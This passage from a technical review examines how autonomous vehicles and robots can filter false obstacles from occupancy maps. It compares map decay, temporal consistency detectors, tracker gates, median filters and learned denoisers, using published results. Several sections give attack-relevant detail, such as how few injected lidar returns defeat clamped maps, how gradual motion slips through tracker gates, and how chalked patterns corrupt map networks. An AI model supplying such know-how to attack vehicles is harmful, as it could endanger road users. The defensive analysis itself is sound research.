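A longer attack takes more crossings to undo. Thirty false returns, or three seconds' worth, raise the log-odds to 25.4, and the cell then needs 63 crossings. Hornung and colleagues describe the same problem in maps of places that change, and they limit the log-odds from above and below, as Yguel and colleagues proposed in 2007. OctoMap's upper limit, a probability of 0.97, corresponds to log-odds of about 3.5, so nine crossings are enough however long the attack lasted.

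The lower limit on log-odds lets the map adapt quickly to real changes, but it also makes false obstacles easier to inject. Without the limit, a patch of road that the lidar has seen empty in 50 scans has log-odds of about −20, and an attacker needs 24 false returns to make it look occupied. With a lower limit of −2, the attacker needs only three.

### Cells that no beam revisits

A false cell never clears if no beam crosses it. The cell may lie in one of the sensor's blind spots or behind another obstacle, or the vehicle may have driven on.

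*Map Memorization and Forgetting in the IARA Autonomous Car* (Teixeira, Mutz and colleagues, 2018) describes false obstacles that appeared without an attacker. IARA is a self-driving Ford Escape at a Brazilian university. When another car overtook it, that car left a trail of occupied cells in the lidar's blind spot, and the trail remained after the car had gone. Leftover cells like these can stop the planner from following its route.

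Their solution, map decay, moves every cell towards its value in a stored map of the same road:

**new value = (10 × current value + 1 × stored value) / 11**

IARA's software does this 20 times a second. Each update removes one eleventh of the difference between the two maps, so half the difference is gone after eight updates, or 0.4 seconds. Obstacles that the lidar detects keep their high values because each scan adds new evidence.

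Map decay should also clear false obstacles that an attack leaves in a blind spot, but it can't distinguish them from real ones there. If a cyclist moves out of the lidar's view and stays beside the car, the cyclist's cells fade as fast as a false obstacle's would, because the stored map shows only empty road. Teixeira and colleagues tested the method on a 3.7-kilometre campus ring road and judged the maps by eye, so they don't report how often it removed real obstacles. The method needs an accurate stored map, and theirs needed manual cleanup.

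TU Chemnitz's *Timebased local OctoMaps* does not need a stored map. It records when each region of the map last changed, and if a region goes without an update for a set time, the software either marks it as free or deletes it. Deleting it is more cautious, because the region then counts as unknown rather than free, and no sensor has shown it to be empty. In a test where one rover drove slowly past another, the method removed all but the most recent traces of the passing rover.

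### Clearing faster, and what goes with it

A map can also clear false obstacles faster if each reading of free space counts for more. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ERA*, measured how many real obstacles the map loses as a result. Their indoor robot has no depth sensor and estimates distances from camera images. When ordinary mapping software used these estimates, errors accumulated until the map showed open passages as blocked.

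In ERA, each cell holds an evidence value between −3 and 3 and counts as occupied if the value is above zero. A free reading subtracts 1.5 and an obstacle reading adds 1.5, but the software resets a negative value to zero before adding. A single obstacle reading can therefore mark any cell as occupied, and one or two free readings clear it again.

Huang and colleagues compared ERA with other update rules on the same 120 simulated routes, using a true depth sensor to check which occupied cells contained real obstacles. They took one of the other rules from a navigation system called ApexNav and adjusted it to clear cells at different speeds.

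| Update rule | False cells left at the end | Real cells left at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Never clear a cell | 100% | 100% |
| ApexNav, 32 free readings to clear | 86.6% | 99.8% |
| ApexNav, 8 free readings | 53.5% | 96.9% |
| ApexNav, 4 free readings | 46.0% | 92.3% |
| ApexNav, 2 free readings | 46.2% | 84.5% |
| Rebuild the map every 30 frames | 24% | 45% |
| ERA | 24.3% | 88.8% |

The ApexNav figures are for cells that have reached their upper limit. Going from four readings to two removed no more false cells but removed another 8% of the real ones. ERA did better partly because it is more selective about which cells it counts as free from a camera view, and partly because it marks every cell the robot has driven through as free. It still removed 11% of the real obstacle cells. The figures count cells, so they don't show whether the lost cells were the edges of large objects or whole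 small objects.

The ERA results apply only partly to attacks. The robot's errors changed with its viewpoint, so moving a little often exposed them. False returns that stop or jump around should clear in the same way, but a mirror image that stays in one place would not. An attacker would also want a false obstacle in the middle of an empty lane, whereas in a related test, 68% of the extra obstacle cells lay within 25 centimetres of a real obstacle and fewer than 1% were more than a metre away.

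### When a missing return counts as evidence

Some robots use a neural network to guess what fills unseen parts of a scene. A wrong guess can block a route just as a false return can. In *Rethinking Learned Occupancy in Autonomous Active Mapping with Observation-Gated Filtering*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) remove such guesses with a simple rule. The planner ignores a predicted point if at least two camera views have covered it and no measured surface lies near it. The software repeats the check after every view, so a later measurement can restore the point.

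In simulations from two starting positions where the robot had mapped poorly, the share of surfaces it mapped rose with the filter from 31% to 47% in one case and from 84% to 96% in the other.

The filter ignores only what the network has predicted. An injected lidar return would count as a measured surface, so the filter would keep the false obstacle and any predictions near it.

The filter also counts a view as covering a point even if another object blocks the line of sight, which could be dangerous on a road. Zhang, Han and colleagues recommend that a version for real missions treat a point as empty only if a beam passes through it and ends farther away. A missing return should not count as evidence. Otherwise, the flooding attack that hid a pedestrian from a lidar in the road tests by Sato and colleagues would also erase the pedestrian from the map. They also recommend requiring stronger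 evidence to remove an obstacle from collision checks than to drop it as a place to explore, since only wrongly removing it from collision checks can cause a crash.

### Separate thresholds for marking and clearing

A cell whose value hovers around a single threshold can flicker between occupied and free. In *Layered Safety* (2026), Yamaguchi, Bena and colleagues prevent this on legged robots by using two thresholds. A cell becomes occupied when the software's confidence that it is occupied reaches the upper threshold, and becomes free only when that confidence drops to the lower one. Between the two, the cell keeps its previous state.

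A cell's confidence also depends on its neighbours. The software adds up the detections around each cell, giving closer ones more weight. If the total is high enough, the cell's confidence rises; otherwise it decays. Isolated points therefore have little effect, while clusters raise confidence quickly.

In a static scene, the full method marked 100% of the cells that real obstacles filled, compared with 39% for an ordinary confidence map. When the researchers rolled a ball through the scene, the figures were 98% and 25%. These percentages do not measure how many empty cells the map wrongly marked as occupied.

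The neighbourhood rule should help with the scattered false points that a lidar with randomised timing reports under attack. But the points of a compact false wall support each other, so the lower threshold would keep the wall in the map for longer. With thresholds of 0.7 and 0.3, for example, a cell that starts at full confidence takes about 1.7 times as long to clear as it would with a single threshold of 0.5.

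### Comparing each scan with the recent past

All of these map rules deal with ordinary errors. Two other methods look for spoofing by checking whether an object in the latest scan is consistent with earlier scans.

*Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) presents 3D-TC2, a method that runs two neural networks side by side. An ordinary detector finds objects in the current scan, while MotionNet uses the previous 20 scans to predict what each cell of a top-down grid should now contain. The software then lays each detected box over the grid and flags a detected car as a possible attack if most of the cells under its box have a different label. A car that suddenly appears usually lies over cells labelled "background".

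The method relies on accurate predictions from MotionNet. It caught 98% of false cars but only 47% to 57% of false pedestrians, depending on the detector. With one detector it also caught 95% of false cyclists, but that figure may be misleading. In scans without an attack, MotionNet correctly labeled at most 10% of the cells in cyclists' boxes, so the same rule could easily flag real cyclists.

*ADoPT* (Cho, Cao and colleagues, 2023) compares the points themselves instead of using boxes and labels. It estimates how each point is moving and uses this to shift the points from the last ten scans to where they should be now. It then adds the new scan and groups all the points into clusters. It discards any cluster that contains older points, because that cluster also appeared in earlier scans. If the remaining clusters differ enough from the past scans, it reports an attack.

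False points can distort the motion estimate by pulling real points towards them. To limit this, the method favours estimates in which all points in a cluster move together.

Cho and colleagues tested both methods on nuScenes data. The ranges for 3D-TC2 come from using two detectors. A false alarm is an attack-free scan that the method flags.

| | 3D-TC2 | ADoPT |
|---|---|---|
| False car detected, up to 200 points | 98–99% | 97% |
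| False cyclist detected, up to 200 points | 46–95% | 98% |
| False pedestrian detected, up to 200 points | 48–57% | 95% |
| False car detected, up to 64 points | 54–84% | 85% |
| False alarms, test with up to 200 points | 20–21% | 4.5% |
| False alarms, test with up to 64 points | 16–17% | 9.3% |

ADoPT is clearly better on small objects and raises fewer false alarms, but its 4.5% false alarm rate is still high for a vehicle that checks every scan. At ten scans a second, that averages one false alarm every 2.2 seconds. Cho and colleagues also chose different clustering settings for the dense and sparse attacks, and a vehicle wouldn't know in advance which attack to expect.

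Most of the attacks that ADoPT missed placed false points right next to a real object, so the points ended up in the same cluster as the object. Cho and colleagues consider these misses harmless because the vehicle has to avoid the real object anyway. That may not hold if the false points make a parked car seem to stick out into the lane.

### What waiting costs

Both methods treat an object with no history of earlier detections as suspicious, but a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van has no such history either. Waiting for more scans helps distinguish the pedestrian from a false obstacle if the false obstacle lasts only briefly, as in the simulations by Ganiuly and colleagues.

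The cost of waiting is easy to calculate. At ten scans a second, waiting for *k* more scans takes *k*/10 seconds. A vehicle travelling at speed *v* covers this distance in the meantime:

**distance = *v* × *k* / 10**

At 10 metres per second, that is one metre per scan. Suppose a pedestrian appears 15 metres ahead of a vehicle at that speed:

| Extra scans | Delay | Distance left | Braking needed to stop in time |
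|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 15 m | 3.3 m/s² |
| 3 | 0.3 s | 12 m | 4.2 m/s² |
| 5 | 0.5 s | 10 m | 5 m/s² |
| 10 | 1 s | 5 m | 10 m/s² |

At 20 metres per second, the vehicle travels two metres during each scan. Waiting for three extra scans means it must brake somewhat harder, while waiting for ten requires an emergency stop at the limit of the tyres' grip.

Computing time adds to the delay. ADoPT took 2.1 seconds to produce a result, and in that time this vehicle would have travelled 21 metres and passed the pedestrian's position. Cho and colleagues could reduce the time to 0.7 seconds while keeping about 87% of the original accuracy, but the vehicle would still travel seven metres. 3D-TC2 needs only about 24 milliseconds per scan, according to You and colleagues, who took the networks' running times from published figures.

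MirrorGuard, the filter by Bouferroum and colleagues, waits for several scans to confirm a false obstacle but holds back only the returns from suspicious directions, so it doesn't delay the rest.

### False obstacles that stay put or move smoothly

You et al. and Cho et al. tested their methods only on false objects that appeared in a single scan. If the attack continues, the false points become part of the history that the method uses for comparison. The next scan then matches that history, and the false obstacle looks as consistent as a parked car.

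Cho and colleagues suggest deleting false points as soon as ADoPT detects them, so that they never enter the history. But a single miss would let them in, and ADoPT missed 15% of the sparse false cars. If each scan were an independent trial, an attacker would need about seven scans on average, or 0.7 seconds, before ADoPT missed one.

Deleting the points could also repeatedly remove a real pedestrian from the map. If the method mistakes someone who has just stepped into view for an attack, it deletes their points from the history as well. In the next scan, the person again seems to have just appeared, so the method may delete their points again.

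Trackers have a similar weakness. They use a test called a gate to reject measurements that are too far from an object's predicted position. For movement along one line, the test is:

**(measured position − predicted position)² / variance ≤ limit**

The variance reflects how uncertain the prediction and the measurement are. A gate set to accept 99% of genuine measurements allows a difference of about 2.6 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is half a metre, a false object can be up to 1.3 metres from the predicted position at every update. An attacker who moves the object gradually stays within that limit, and the tracker updates its prediction to follow.

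*Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* tested this with a standard tracker. In one scenario, the attacker injected ten clusters of 65 points over two seconds, behind a real car 35 metres away. The spacing of the clusters made a false vehicle seem to accelerate towards the victim. The detector reported eight of the ten as vehicles and the gate accepted all eight, so the tracker predicted a collision just over a second away.

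In a highway scenario, the attacker made a real car ahead seem to pull away by placing false points farther and farther beyond it. This took five injections in one second. A vehicle with adaptive cruise control would speed up and close in on the real car.

These two attacks were simulated, and neither the laser nor the target vehicle moved in the paper's physical tests. Sato and colleagues later injected a false wall in front of a moving car, but keeping a false object on a chosen path at road speed is harder.

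Using more past scans can even make detectors easier to fool. In *ATLAS*, Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) added false vehicles to recorded driving data for 32 scans at a time, about 3.2 seconds. Some stayed at a fixed place on the road and others kept a constant distance from the recording car. The CenterPoint detector reported fixed vehicles made of 500 to 1,000 points in 32% of cases when it used one scan and in 45% when it used four. A different detector that used eight scans reported them in 54%. For fixed vehicles made of only 100 to 200 points, CenterPoint's rates were similar, at 16% with one scan and 18% with four.

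Zhang, Panse and colleagues suspect that the problem comes partly from training. Developers often paste recorded objects into other scenes to give a detector more examples, and this closely resembles an injection attack. In a separate test, they gave a detector a memory of which space should be occupied, to compare with each new scan. With this memory, the false vehicles succeeded more often in five of six settings than without it.

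The same memory made attacks that hide real vehicles slightly less successful in all six settings of a second test. Using more scans also helped CenterPoint, which missed the hidden vehicle in 77% of cases with one scan and 59% with four when the attack removed points from a 60-degree sector. Shortening a detector's history to keep out false cars could therefore make it miss more real ones.

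## Denoising with fixed filters and neural networks

Denoising replaces a corrupted input with an estimate of the clean one. Unlike temporal filtering, it can work on a single scan, image or map without waiting for more evidence. A fixed filter applies one rule everywhere, while a neural network learns from examples what clean data look like. Either method can remove a false obstacle only if that obstacle differs measurably from real ones.

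### What a median filter deletes

A median filter replaces each value with the middle value in its neighbourhood. In a grid where occupied cells are 1 and free cells are 0, a 3×3 median filter marks a cell as occupied only if at least five cells among it and its eight neighbours are occupied.

The neighbourhood of a lone false cell contains only one occupied cell, so the filter deletes it. A real pole that fills one cell disappears in the same way. But a solid false obstacle, three cells wide and three deep, loses only its four corners:

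```
before         after
. . . . .      . . . . .
. # # # .      . . # . .
. # # # .      . # # # .
. # # # .      . . # . .
. . . . .      . . . . .
```

Each corner has four occupied cells in its neighbourhood, one fewer than the filter requires, so the filter deletes it. The middle of each side has six and the centre has nine, so those five cells remain. Running the filter twice more would delete them too, along with any real object of the same size and shape.

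| Shape on the grid | Occupied cells | Left after one pass |
|---|---|---|
| Lone false cell | 1 | 0 |
| Real pole | 1 | 0 |
| Real pedestrian touching a 2×2 block | 4 | 0 |
| Real fence, one cell thick and ten long | 10 | 0 |
| Solid 3×3 false obstacle | 9 | 5 |

The fence matters because lidar measures only the surfaces that face it. With half-metre cells, the back of a real car can appear as a line four cells long and one cell deep, which the filter deletes completely. The filter would also delete a false wall one cell deep, but if the wall were two cells deep, it would lose only its ends. In Sato and colleagues' tests on an older lidar, injected shapes shifted by about 35 centimetres between scans, which could be enough to spread a false wall over two rows of cells.

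Smaller cells don't solve the problem. If cells are 10 centimetres across, a pedestrian fills perhaps 15 of them, so the filter keeps the pedestrian, but it also keeps a false obstacle of the same size.

Another fixed rule filters cells by the strength of their evidence. *Transformation & Translation Occupancy Grid Mapping* (2025) describes a cleaning step that resets cells with doubtful values to unexplored and rounds the rest to occupied or free, but warns that this may discard important occupied cells. Under attack, the rule could easily keep a false obstacle and remove a real one. A false wall that has received returns over several scans has high values and stays, while a distant pedestrian hit by a few beams has low values and may be reset. Resetting a cell to unexplored is at least safer than marking it as free.

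### Training a network to clean a map

A neural network can use patterns larger than a 3×3 window. To train one, developers need pairs of maps, each with a corrupted map and its clean version. The network estimates the clean map from the corrupted one, and training adjusts the network to reduce the difference between its estimate and the actual clean map.

The clean grid in each training pair can come from a more accurate sensor. In *Deep RADAR Inverse Sensor Models for Dynamic Occupancy Grid Maps*, Wei, Yan and Schreier (2023) trained a network to turn sparse, noisy radar detections into a grid, using lidar-based grids as the correct answers. The network outperformed hand-written geometric rules in high-speed driving. Such recordings contain only natural errors, so a developer who wants the network to remove injected obstacles has to add examples to the training data, and the network learns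 only from the attacks the developer thought of.

Many of these networks are encoder-decoders. The encoder condenses the map into a coarser summary that combines information from distant cells, and the decoder expands it back to full size. In a common version, the U-Net, shortcuts carry fine detail directly from the encoder to the decoder. The U-Net in *High-Speed Robot Navigation using Predicted Occupancy Maps* (2020) takes a robot's occupancy map and predicts an expanded one, in which each cell is occupied, free or unknown. *Evidential Occupancy Grid Map Augmentation using Deep Learning* (2018) compared U-Nets with another design, the ResNet, on grids of road scenes. The ResNets were more accurate, the U-Nets were considerably faster, and developers could tune either network towards filling gaps in the map or towards reliable filtering.

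Part of that tuning lies in the loss, the number that training tries to make small. A suitable loss for cleaning a grid makes a lost obstacle more costly than a leftover false one:

**loss = −average of [*w* × *y* × ln *q* + (1 − *y*) × ln(1 − *q*)]**

Here *y* is 1 if the cell is really occupied and 0 if it is free, and *q* is the network's estimate of the probability that it is occupied. The weight *w* sets how much more a lost obstacle costs. Suppose that a certain pattern of cells is a real obstacle in a share *s* of the training maps. The estimate that minimises the loss for that pattern is:

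***q* = *w* × *s* / (*w* × *s* + 1 − *s*)**

If the software keeps cells with *q* above 0.5, it keeps the pattern whenever *s* is greater than 1/(1 + *w*). This means more than half the examples have to be real when *w* = 1, but only more than one in six when *w* = 5.

The formula also shows why the mix of training data matters. If half the car-shaped groups of cells in the training maps are false, training with *w* = 1 favors neither keeping nor deleting them. On a real road, nearly every car-shaped group is a car, so almost every deletion would be a mistake. A high *w* corrects for this, but it also makes the network keep more false cars.

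A diffusion model cleans in many small steps. During training, developers mix clean maps with increasing amounts of random noise:

**noisy map = √*a* × clean map + √(1 − *a*) × random noise**

As *a* falls from 1 towards 0, less of the map remains. The network learns to estimate the noise so that the software can subtract it a little at a time. To clean a corrupted input, the software adds a moderate amount of noise to hide the corruption, then removes the noise in the same way. But noise strong enough to hide a false obstacle will also hide a real one of the same size, and the network then fills the space with whatever usually appeared there in its training maps.

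Both kinds of network can therefore make dangerous mistakes. They can erase an object that was rare in training, such as an overturned lorry, or invent a plausible one.

### Removing points around a hidden car

The most thoroughly tested learned filter for lidar points is designed for attacks that hide a real car, not ones that inject false obstacles. Objects placed on or near a parked car, such as pieces of cardboard or an exercise ball, can make a detector miss the car. The filter, described in *Towards Real-Time Defense against Object-Based LiDAR Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), removes the points that come from those objects so that the detector can find the car again.

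The software first removes the ground and groups the remaining points in front of the vehicle into clusters. If the most car-like cluster has no matching detection, a network estimates where the surface of a hidden car would be. The network has one decoder that produces 128 surface points for sparse clusters and another that produces 512 for dense ones. The software then deletes every point in the cluster too far from the estimated surface.

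Trying to recognise the attacker's objects would be much harder, because they can have almost any shape, whereas cars vary little. Training minimises a loss with three terms:

**loss = point errors + *α* × surface error + *β* × curvature error**

The point errors measure how well the software separates the car's points from the others. The surface error is the average distance between the estimated and true surfaces, measured in both directions, and the curvature error compares their local shape. Training alternates between improving the network and adjusting the distance at which the software deletes a point. A lost car point and a leftover point from the attacker's objects count equally in the point errors, so this part of the loss gives no extra protection to real obstacles.

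Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested the filter on KITTI recordings against four published attacks. For each attack and distance range, they chose 60 scans in which the attack had hidden the car. With the filter, the detector found the car in 88% to 95% of these scans. With an earlier defence that searched for the attacker's points, it found the car in 75% to 88%, but that defence took two to three seconds per scan. The filter and detector together took less than 0.06 seconds.

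A smoothing filter designed for objects with specially shaped surfaces recovered the car in only 12% and 4% of scans under two attacks that used ordinary objects. The learned filter recovered it in 93% and 92%.

The network also worked fairly well against attacks it hadn't been trained on. When trained on two of the attacks and tested on the other two, it recovered the car in 87% to 92% of scans. In a harder test, Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained it only on random clusters of points added to clean scans. It then recovered 72% to 90% of the cars against one of the attacks, with the worst results beyond 40 metres.

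On a real road, the rates were between 87% and 93% when the hidden car was a parked sedan. The rate fell to 80% for a van, even though the training data for that test included vans. The van figure comes from only 30 scans, but it suggests the expected weakness with less common shapes.

The filter can also produce a false obstacle. In simulated streets, the detector reported a bus shelter as a car in 2.1% of filtered scans, a billboard in 1.3% and a traffic barricade in 1.1%. At ten scans a second, 2.1% is about one false car every five seconds while the shelter is in view. The detector may also report some of these objects as cars without the filter.

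How fast the filter and detector run depends on the computer. On an Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for robots and vehicles, the two together took 0.12 seconds per scan with one detector and 0.09 seconds with another. The slower combination would fall behind a lidar that produces ten scans a second.

None of the attacks was adaptive. An attacker who knew about the filter could try to keep the added points close to the car's surface, where they would pass the distance test.

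The method can't simply be reversed to delete false obstacles. It starts only when the detector reports nothing, so a false car that the detector accepts never triggers it. If the detector ignores a false cluster, the network fits a car to it and keeps the points that match, which could make the false car more convincing. The cardboard and the ball are also solid objects, and they disappear from the map if the occupancy grid is built from the cleaned points. The grid would therefore be better built from the original points, which still include the car because the attack hid it only from the detector.

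### Smoothing range images

Many networks that label lidar points first arrange them as a range image, in which each row is one of the lidar's lasers, each column is a direction, and each pixel holds a distance. In *Efficient Model-Based Purification Against Adversarial Attacks for LiDAR Segmentation*, Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues (2025) built a small filter for such images. The attack they defended against changes each distance by a limited amount, chosen to make the network mislabel points, and does not add a new object.

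The filter looks for a clean image *Y* that makes this total as small as possible:

**½ × (difference from the received image)² + *λ* × *R*(*Y*) + *μ* × (differences between neighbouring pixels)²**

The first term keeps the image close to the lidar measurements. *R* measures how far the image departs from normal range images, and the filter learns it from examples. The last term favours smooth surfaces. Finding the best image would ordinarily take many rounds of calculation. Gkillas and colleagues fixed the number of rounds at five and trained them together as one network, a technique called deep unrolling. This network has about 50,000 parameters, compared with 4 million in the labelling network and 5 million in a rival filter.

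They scored the labels by overlap with the correct ones, where 1 is perfect. On SemanticKITTI, a labelled version of the KITTI recordings, a medium-strength attack lowered the score from 0.647 to 0.469. The filter raised it to 0.593, recovering 70% of the loss. On SemanticPOSS, a dataset recorded on a university campus, the filter recovered between 57% and 59% of the loss.

These averages include a poor result for cars. On the campus recordings, the score for cars fell from 0.787 to 0.417, and the filter raised it only to 0.547, about a third of the way back. Retraining the labelling network on attacked examples raised it to 0.671. For people, the filter worked better than retraining, recovering about three quarters of the loss compared with less than a third.

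Results from a real vehicle were weaker still. Gkillas and colleagues drove a car with a 16-laser lidar through a city for 20 minutes and applied the attack to the recorded data. The recordings had no hand-made labels, so they treated the network's labels for the unattacked scans as correct, and unattacked data would therefore score exactly 1. At the middle attack strength, the attacked data scored 0.361 and the filtered data 0.437. The filter recovered 12% of the loss, but still did better than the two methods it was compared with.

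Gkillas and colleagues say the filter runs in real time on the car's Jetson Orin but give no time per scan. The attacker knew the labelling network but didn't design the attack to pass the filter.

Under the same formula, the filter would probably leave a coherent false wall in place. Neighbouring pixels inside the wall have similar distances, so the smoothness term would change little there. The distance jumps at the wall's edges, as it does at the edges of a real car. Deleting the wall would make the result very different from the received image, which the first term penalises. Speckle from a lidar with randomised timing should be easier to remove, because each false pixel differs sharply from its neighbours.

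### Glare and an indoor robot

Glare causes false obstacles without an attacker, so it offers a rare chance to compare a fixed filter with a learned one on an occupancy grid. *Reliability-Guided Depth Fusion for Glare-Resilient Navigation Costmaps* (Tsai, 2026) studies a robot whose depth camera measures distance by projecting an infrared pattern. Polished floors and glass distort the pattern, and the wrong distances build up into false obstacles.

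Tsai's method doesn't repair the distances. A small network gives each pixel a reliability score *R* between 0 and 1, and the software ignores readings that score below 0.3. The others change the cell's value in proportion to their score:

**new value = 0.85 × old value + 0.15 × *R* × reading**

Tsai chose this approach because a network that fills in missing distances can produce a surface that isn't there, which may be more dangerous than reporting the measurement as bad.

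To train the network, Tsai needed distances unaffected by glare. The software compared views from different positions and kept only surfaces that stayed in the same place as the camera moved. In a test with artificial errors lasting three frames, a filter that only compared successive frames let 45% of them through. The comparison between positions let through less than 1.2%, even when the errors lasted five frames.

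The table shows the results under severe glare. Free space recovered is the share of truly free space that the map showed as free.

| Method | False obstacle rate | Free space recovered | Emergency stops per 10 m | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.432 | 51.5% | 6.84 | 28.6% |
| Discard invalid or out-of-range distances | 0.350 | 62.0% | 5.10 | 45.5% |
| Spatial median | 0.310 | 65.0% | 4.50 | 52.0% |
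| Temporal rejection | 0.245 | 71.0% | 3.20 | 68.5% |
| Reliability scores | 0.056 | 89.7% | 0.85 | 91.4% |

The median filter removed a little over a quarter of the false obstacles, while the reliability scores removed 87%. Glare affects whole patches of the image, so neighbouring pixels are often wrong together and the filter has few correct values to work with. The filter did better under mild glare, cutting the false obstacle rate from 0.168 to 0.095, but the reliability scores cut it to 0.024. The network took 6.5 milliseconds per frame on the robot's computer, and the complete map update took 16.5 milliseconds.

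When Tsai made the filter stricter by raising the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.4, the false obstacle rate fell further, to 0.035, but the share of successful runs also fell, from 91.4% to 82.5%. Tsai attributes the drop in successful runs to the loss of genuine edges.

The results don't include a count of real obstacles lost. Neither of the two map measures would reveal such losses, since an entirely empty map would have no false obstacles and would recover all the free space. The update formula suggests that losses are possible. If a cell keeps receiving obstacle readings with the same reliability, its value settles at that reliability. The software marks a cell as occupied at 0.7 and clears it below 0.5, so a real obstacle whose readings all score 0.6 would never appear on the map. An obstacle already on the map would disappear within about half a second if its readings dropped to 0.4. Tsai warns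 that the method may leave out obstacles when most of the view looks unreliable, for example near large mirrors or wet floors.

An attack could also lack the signature the network learned. Glare artefacts move when the camera does, but a flat mirror's image of a stationary object stays in place, so the comparison between positions would classify the image as a real surface.

### False road boundaries that survive filtering

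Attacks on camera images show how much a filter's success depends on the kind of change it has to remove. Lou and colleagues used a flashlight or a roadside patch to mislead the networks that map road edges from camera images. In *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) used their tool, MIRAGE, to look for changes that resemble ordinary shadows, wet patches or road texture.

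MIRAGE uses a diffusion model trained on driving scenes. It converts the vehicle's six camera images into the model's compressed form, changes that form slightly and generates new images of the same road. The true road layout guides the generation, so lanes and edges stay where they were. A second model that links pictures to text steers the changes towards shadows or wet surfaces. Over 30 rounds, MIRAGE runs the mapping network on the images and adjusts the change to increase the network's errors. An attacker needs full access to the mapping network but no access to the planner.

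Wang, Song and colleagues used 100 nuScenes scenes to test whether MIRAGE could add false road boundaries and 100 to test whether it could hide real ones. They compared MIRAGE with pixel noise, which changes every pixel slightly, and with a printed-patch attack, both inserted digitally.

| Attack | Change in boundaries per scene | Planner stopped short or swerved | Planned path crossed a road boundary |
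|---|---|---|---|
| Adding boundaries: MIRAGE | +1.88 | 33% | 15% |
| Adding boundaries: pixel noise | −1.82 | 25% | 11% |
| Adding boundaries: patch | −0.06 | 5% | 3% |
| Hiding boundaries: MIRAGE | −4.7 | 33% | 52% |
| Hiding boundaries: pixel noise | −5.9 | 34% | 55% |
| Hiding boundaries: patch | −1.6 | 20% | 39% |

The planner, a version of A*, counted as stopping short if its path ended more than 5 metres before the goal, and as swerving if the path moved more than 3.5 metres sideways. Only MIRAGE increased the total number of boundaries. Pixel noise reduced it but disturbed the planner almost as often, so a map error can make a vehicle stop even when the map has fewer boundaries than before.

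Wang, Song and colleagues also report that MIRAGE raised the planned path's cost in 93% of scenes when adding boundaries and in 96% when hiding them. These figures are a weak measure of danger, because any increase in cost counts. The patch raised the cost in 87% of scenes in the test where it changed almost no boundaries.

The images were cleaned with JPEG compression, a median filter or DiffPure before the mapping network received them. DiffPure adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model.

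| Filter | Hidden boundaries recovered, pixel noise | Hidden boundaries recovered, MIRAGE | Added boundaries removed, MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 54% | 19% | 7% |
| Median | 80.7% | 35.7% | 32% |
| DiffPure | 80.4% | 32.6% | 78% |

A median filter suppresses pixel noise, which varies sharply from one pixel to the next. A shadow covers thousands of neighbouring pixels with similar values, so the median inside it is still dark. Similarly, filtering the solid block on the grid removes only its corners.

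DiffPure did much better at removing false boundaries than at restoring real ones. Removing false boundaries matters more for defending against false obstacles, and the result is fairly encouraging, although about a quarter of the added boundaries remained. The comparison uses only the number of boundaries per scene, so it can't show whether a filter deleted the false boundary or a real one nearby. However, the filters seem to do little damage to nearly clean images. In the test where the patch attack had almost no effect, the mapping network found 8.94 to 8.97 boundaries per scene after filtering, compared with 8.97 in the original images.

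MIRAGE adjusted the images without accounting for the filters, so an adaptive attacker who included DiffPure in the search might keep more of the false boundaries.

The changes are hard to recognise as an attack. Two AI models that judge images rated 80% and 84% of MIRAGE's pictures as realistic, compared with 97% and 99% of the originals. The mapping network also makes similar mistakes without an attacker. Wang, Song and colleagues selected the 150 unmodified scenes where the network had done worst, and in the worst groups the planned path crossed a road boundary in 24% to 28% of cases.

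For a physical test, researchers chalked the main outlines of two MIRAGE patterns onto a private road and drove over it in a car with a roof camera. One drawing made the central lane divider disappear from the map. The other added a pedestrian crossing and a short piece of road edge that didn't exist. The chalk copies were rough, so the attack doesn't seem to need precise reproduction. However, the test covered one stretch of road, and the map didn't control the car.

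The added boundaries had only a small effect on VAD, a different driving network that plans a path directly from camera images. When Wang, Song and colleagues gave it the images with added boundaries, its planned path moved by 0.45 metres on average. The two other attacks moved the path almost as far. The researchers suggest that VAD's use of several frames gives it some protection.

### Cleaning the occupancy map itself

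Most networks that work directly on occupancy maps were built for other purposes. Deng, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Abnormal Occupancy Grid Map Recognition using Attention Network*, trained one to label whole maps as normal or abnormal. They collected 6,916 maps from a robot vacuum cleaner in homes, offices, shops and other buildings. Abnormal maps had overlapping rooms, blurred edges or missing areas, often because of glass walls or long corridors. The network labelled 96.23% of the test maps correctly. Its output could be used to make a robot map a room again, but the network doesn't remove anything from the map, and a neat false obstacle would have none of the faults it was trained to recognise.

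SceneSense, a diffusion model for three-dimensional occupancy maps, changes the map by predicting what lies in places the lidar can't see. Achey, Reed and colleagues (2025) used it on a four-legged robot in *Robust Robotic Exploration and Mapping Using Generative Occupancy Map Synthesis*, where it filled in areas such as the floor directly around the robot's feet. The model starts with random noise and removes it in 30 steps. At every step, the software restores the observed cells so the model can't alter them. The software then adds the predictions to an OctoMap, usually with less weight than a real measurement.

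This rule protects real obstacles that the lidar has measured, but it would also protect a false wall injected into the lidar data, because the wall would count as observed. The model would then use the wall to predict what lies around it, and might extend it into unseen space.

In tests at narrow corners, the predictions cut the average time from 26 to 21 seconds, and the robot no longer got stuck. On longer runs, a version that predicted areas farther away never finished exploring, because the planner treated predicted space as observed space and stopped too early. A network that deletes false obstacles would create a similar problem if the planner treated the cleared cells as space that a sensor had found empty. Each prediction took 0.44 seconds, during which a car moving at 10 metres per second travels 4.4 metres. Achey and colleagues tested the system only indoors and without an attacker.

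No published study seems to have injected false cells into a driving grid and trained a network to remove them. Judging from related work, a small network could probably learn to remove scattered false cells, because they resemble the natural errors that Tsai's network recognised in a few milliseconds. A developer might not have to predict every attack, since Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained a fairly good filter using only random clusters. But their network had a known target, a car that was really there. When an attack puts a false wall on an empty road, the correct result is empty road, so there is no hidden shape for the network to find.

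A network that receives only the finished grid would be at a further disadvantage, because the grid no longer contains the brightness of the returns or shows which beams passed through gaps in an object. If a false car fills the same cells as a real one, with the same values, the network cannot distinguish them, however it is trained. A useful experiment would place real and false obstacles of the same size in the same positions, count how many of each the network deleted, and then let the attacker adapt to the network.

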